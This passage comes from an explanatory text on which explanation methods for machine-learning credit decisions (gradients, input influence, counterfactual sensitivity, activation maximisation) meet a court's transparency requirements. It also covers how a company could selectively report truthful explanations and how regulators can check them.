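The gradient is exact, but it would mislead the applicant into keeping x1 low, when raising x1 above 0.8 would by itself turn the refusal into an approval. Quantitative Input Influence measures the effect on the decision but doesn't show what change would have been enough. Only the last two results give the information the Court described. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes a similar idea for support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes with a boundary. The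 idea is to measure how much a person's data would have to change to reach the boundary.

Activation maximisation is unsuitable for this purpose. The input with the highest score in the toy network is (1, 1), which describes an ideal applicant and is the same for everyone who is refused, so it doesn't show how the classifier used a particular person's data. A picture of a hidden unit would be even further from what the Court requires.

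Even the right kind of sensitivity result may not be enough. The Court left that assessment to the Austrian court, and its general requirement to explain the procedure and principles goes beyond a single "what if". The customer would probably also need to know which data the company used, since she can't correct a wrong address or an old debt without knowing it was included. A sensitivity result also doesn't justify the decision, even if it is true. If changing someone's place of birth leaves the score unchanged, the model may still disadvantage people born abroad through their postcode.

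The company can also choose which change to report. In the example, it could truthfully mention only x1, only x2 or a combination of both. Mittelstadt warns that an accurate explanation can mislead in this way, and gives the example of a law school that could explain an admission decision by exam results and leave out the influence of ethnicity. An applicant who receives a single sentence cannot notice the omission, but a regulator or court can if it is able to run the model on other changes. Under the judgment, a company that claims the information contains trade secrets has to submit it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.
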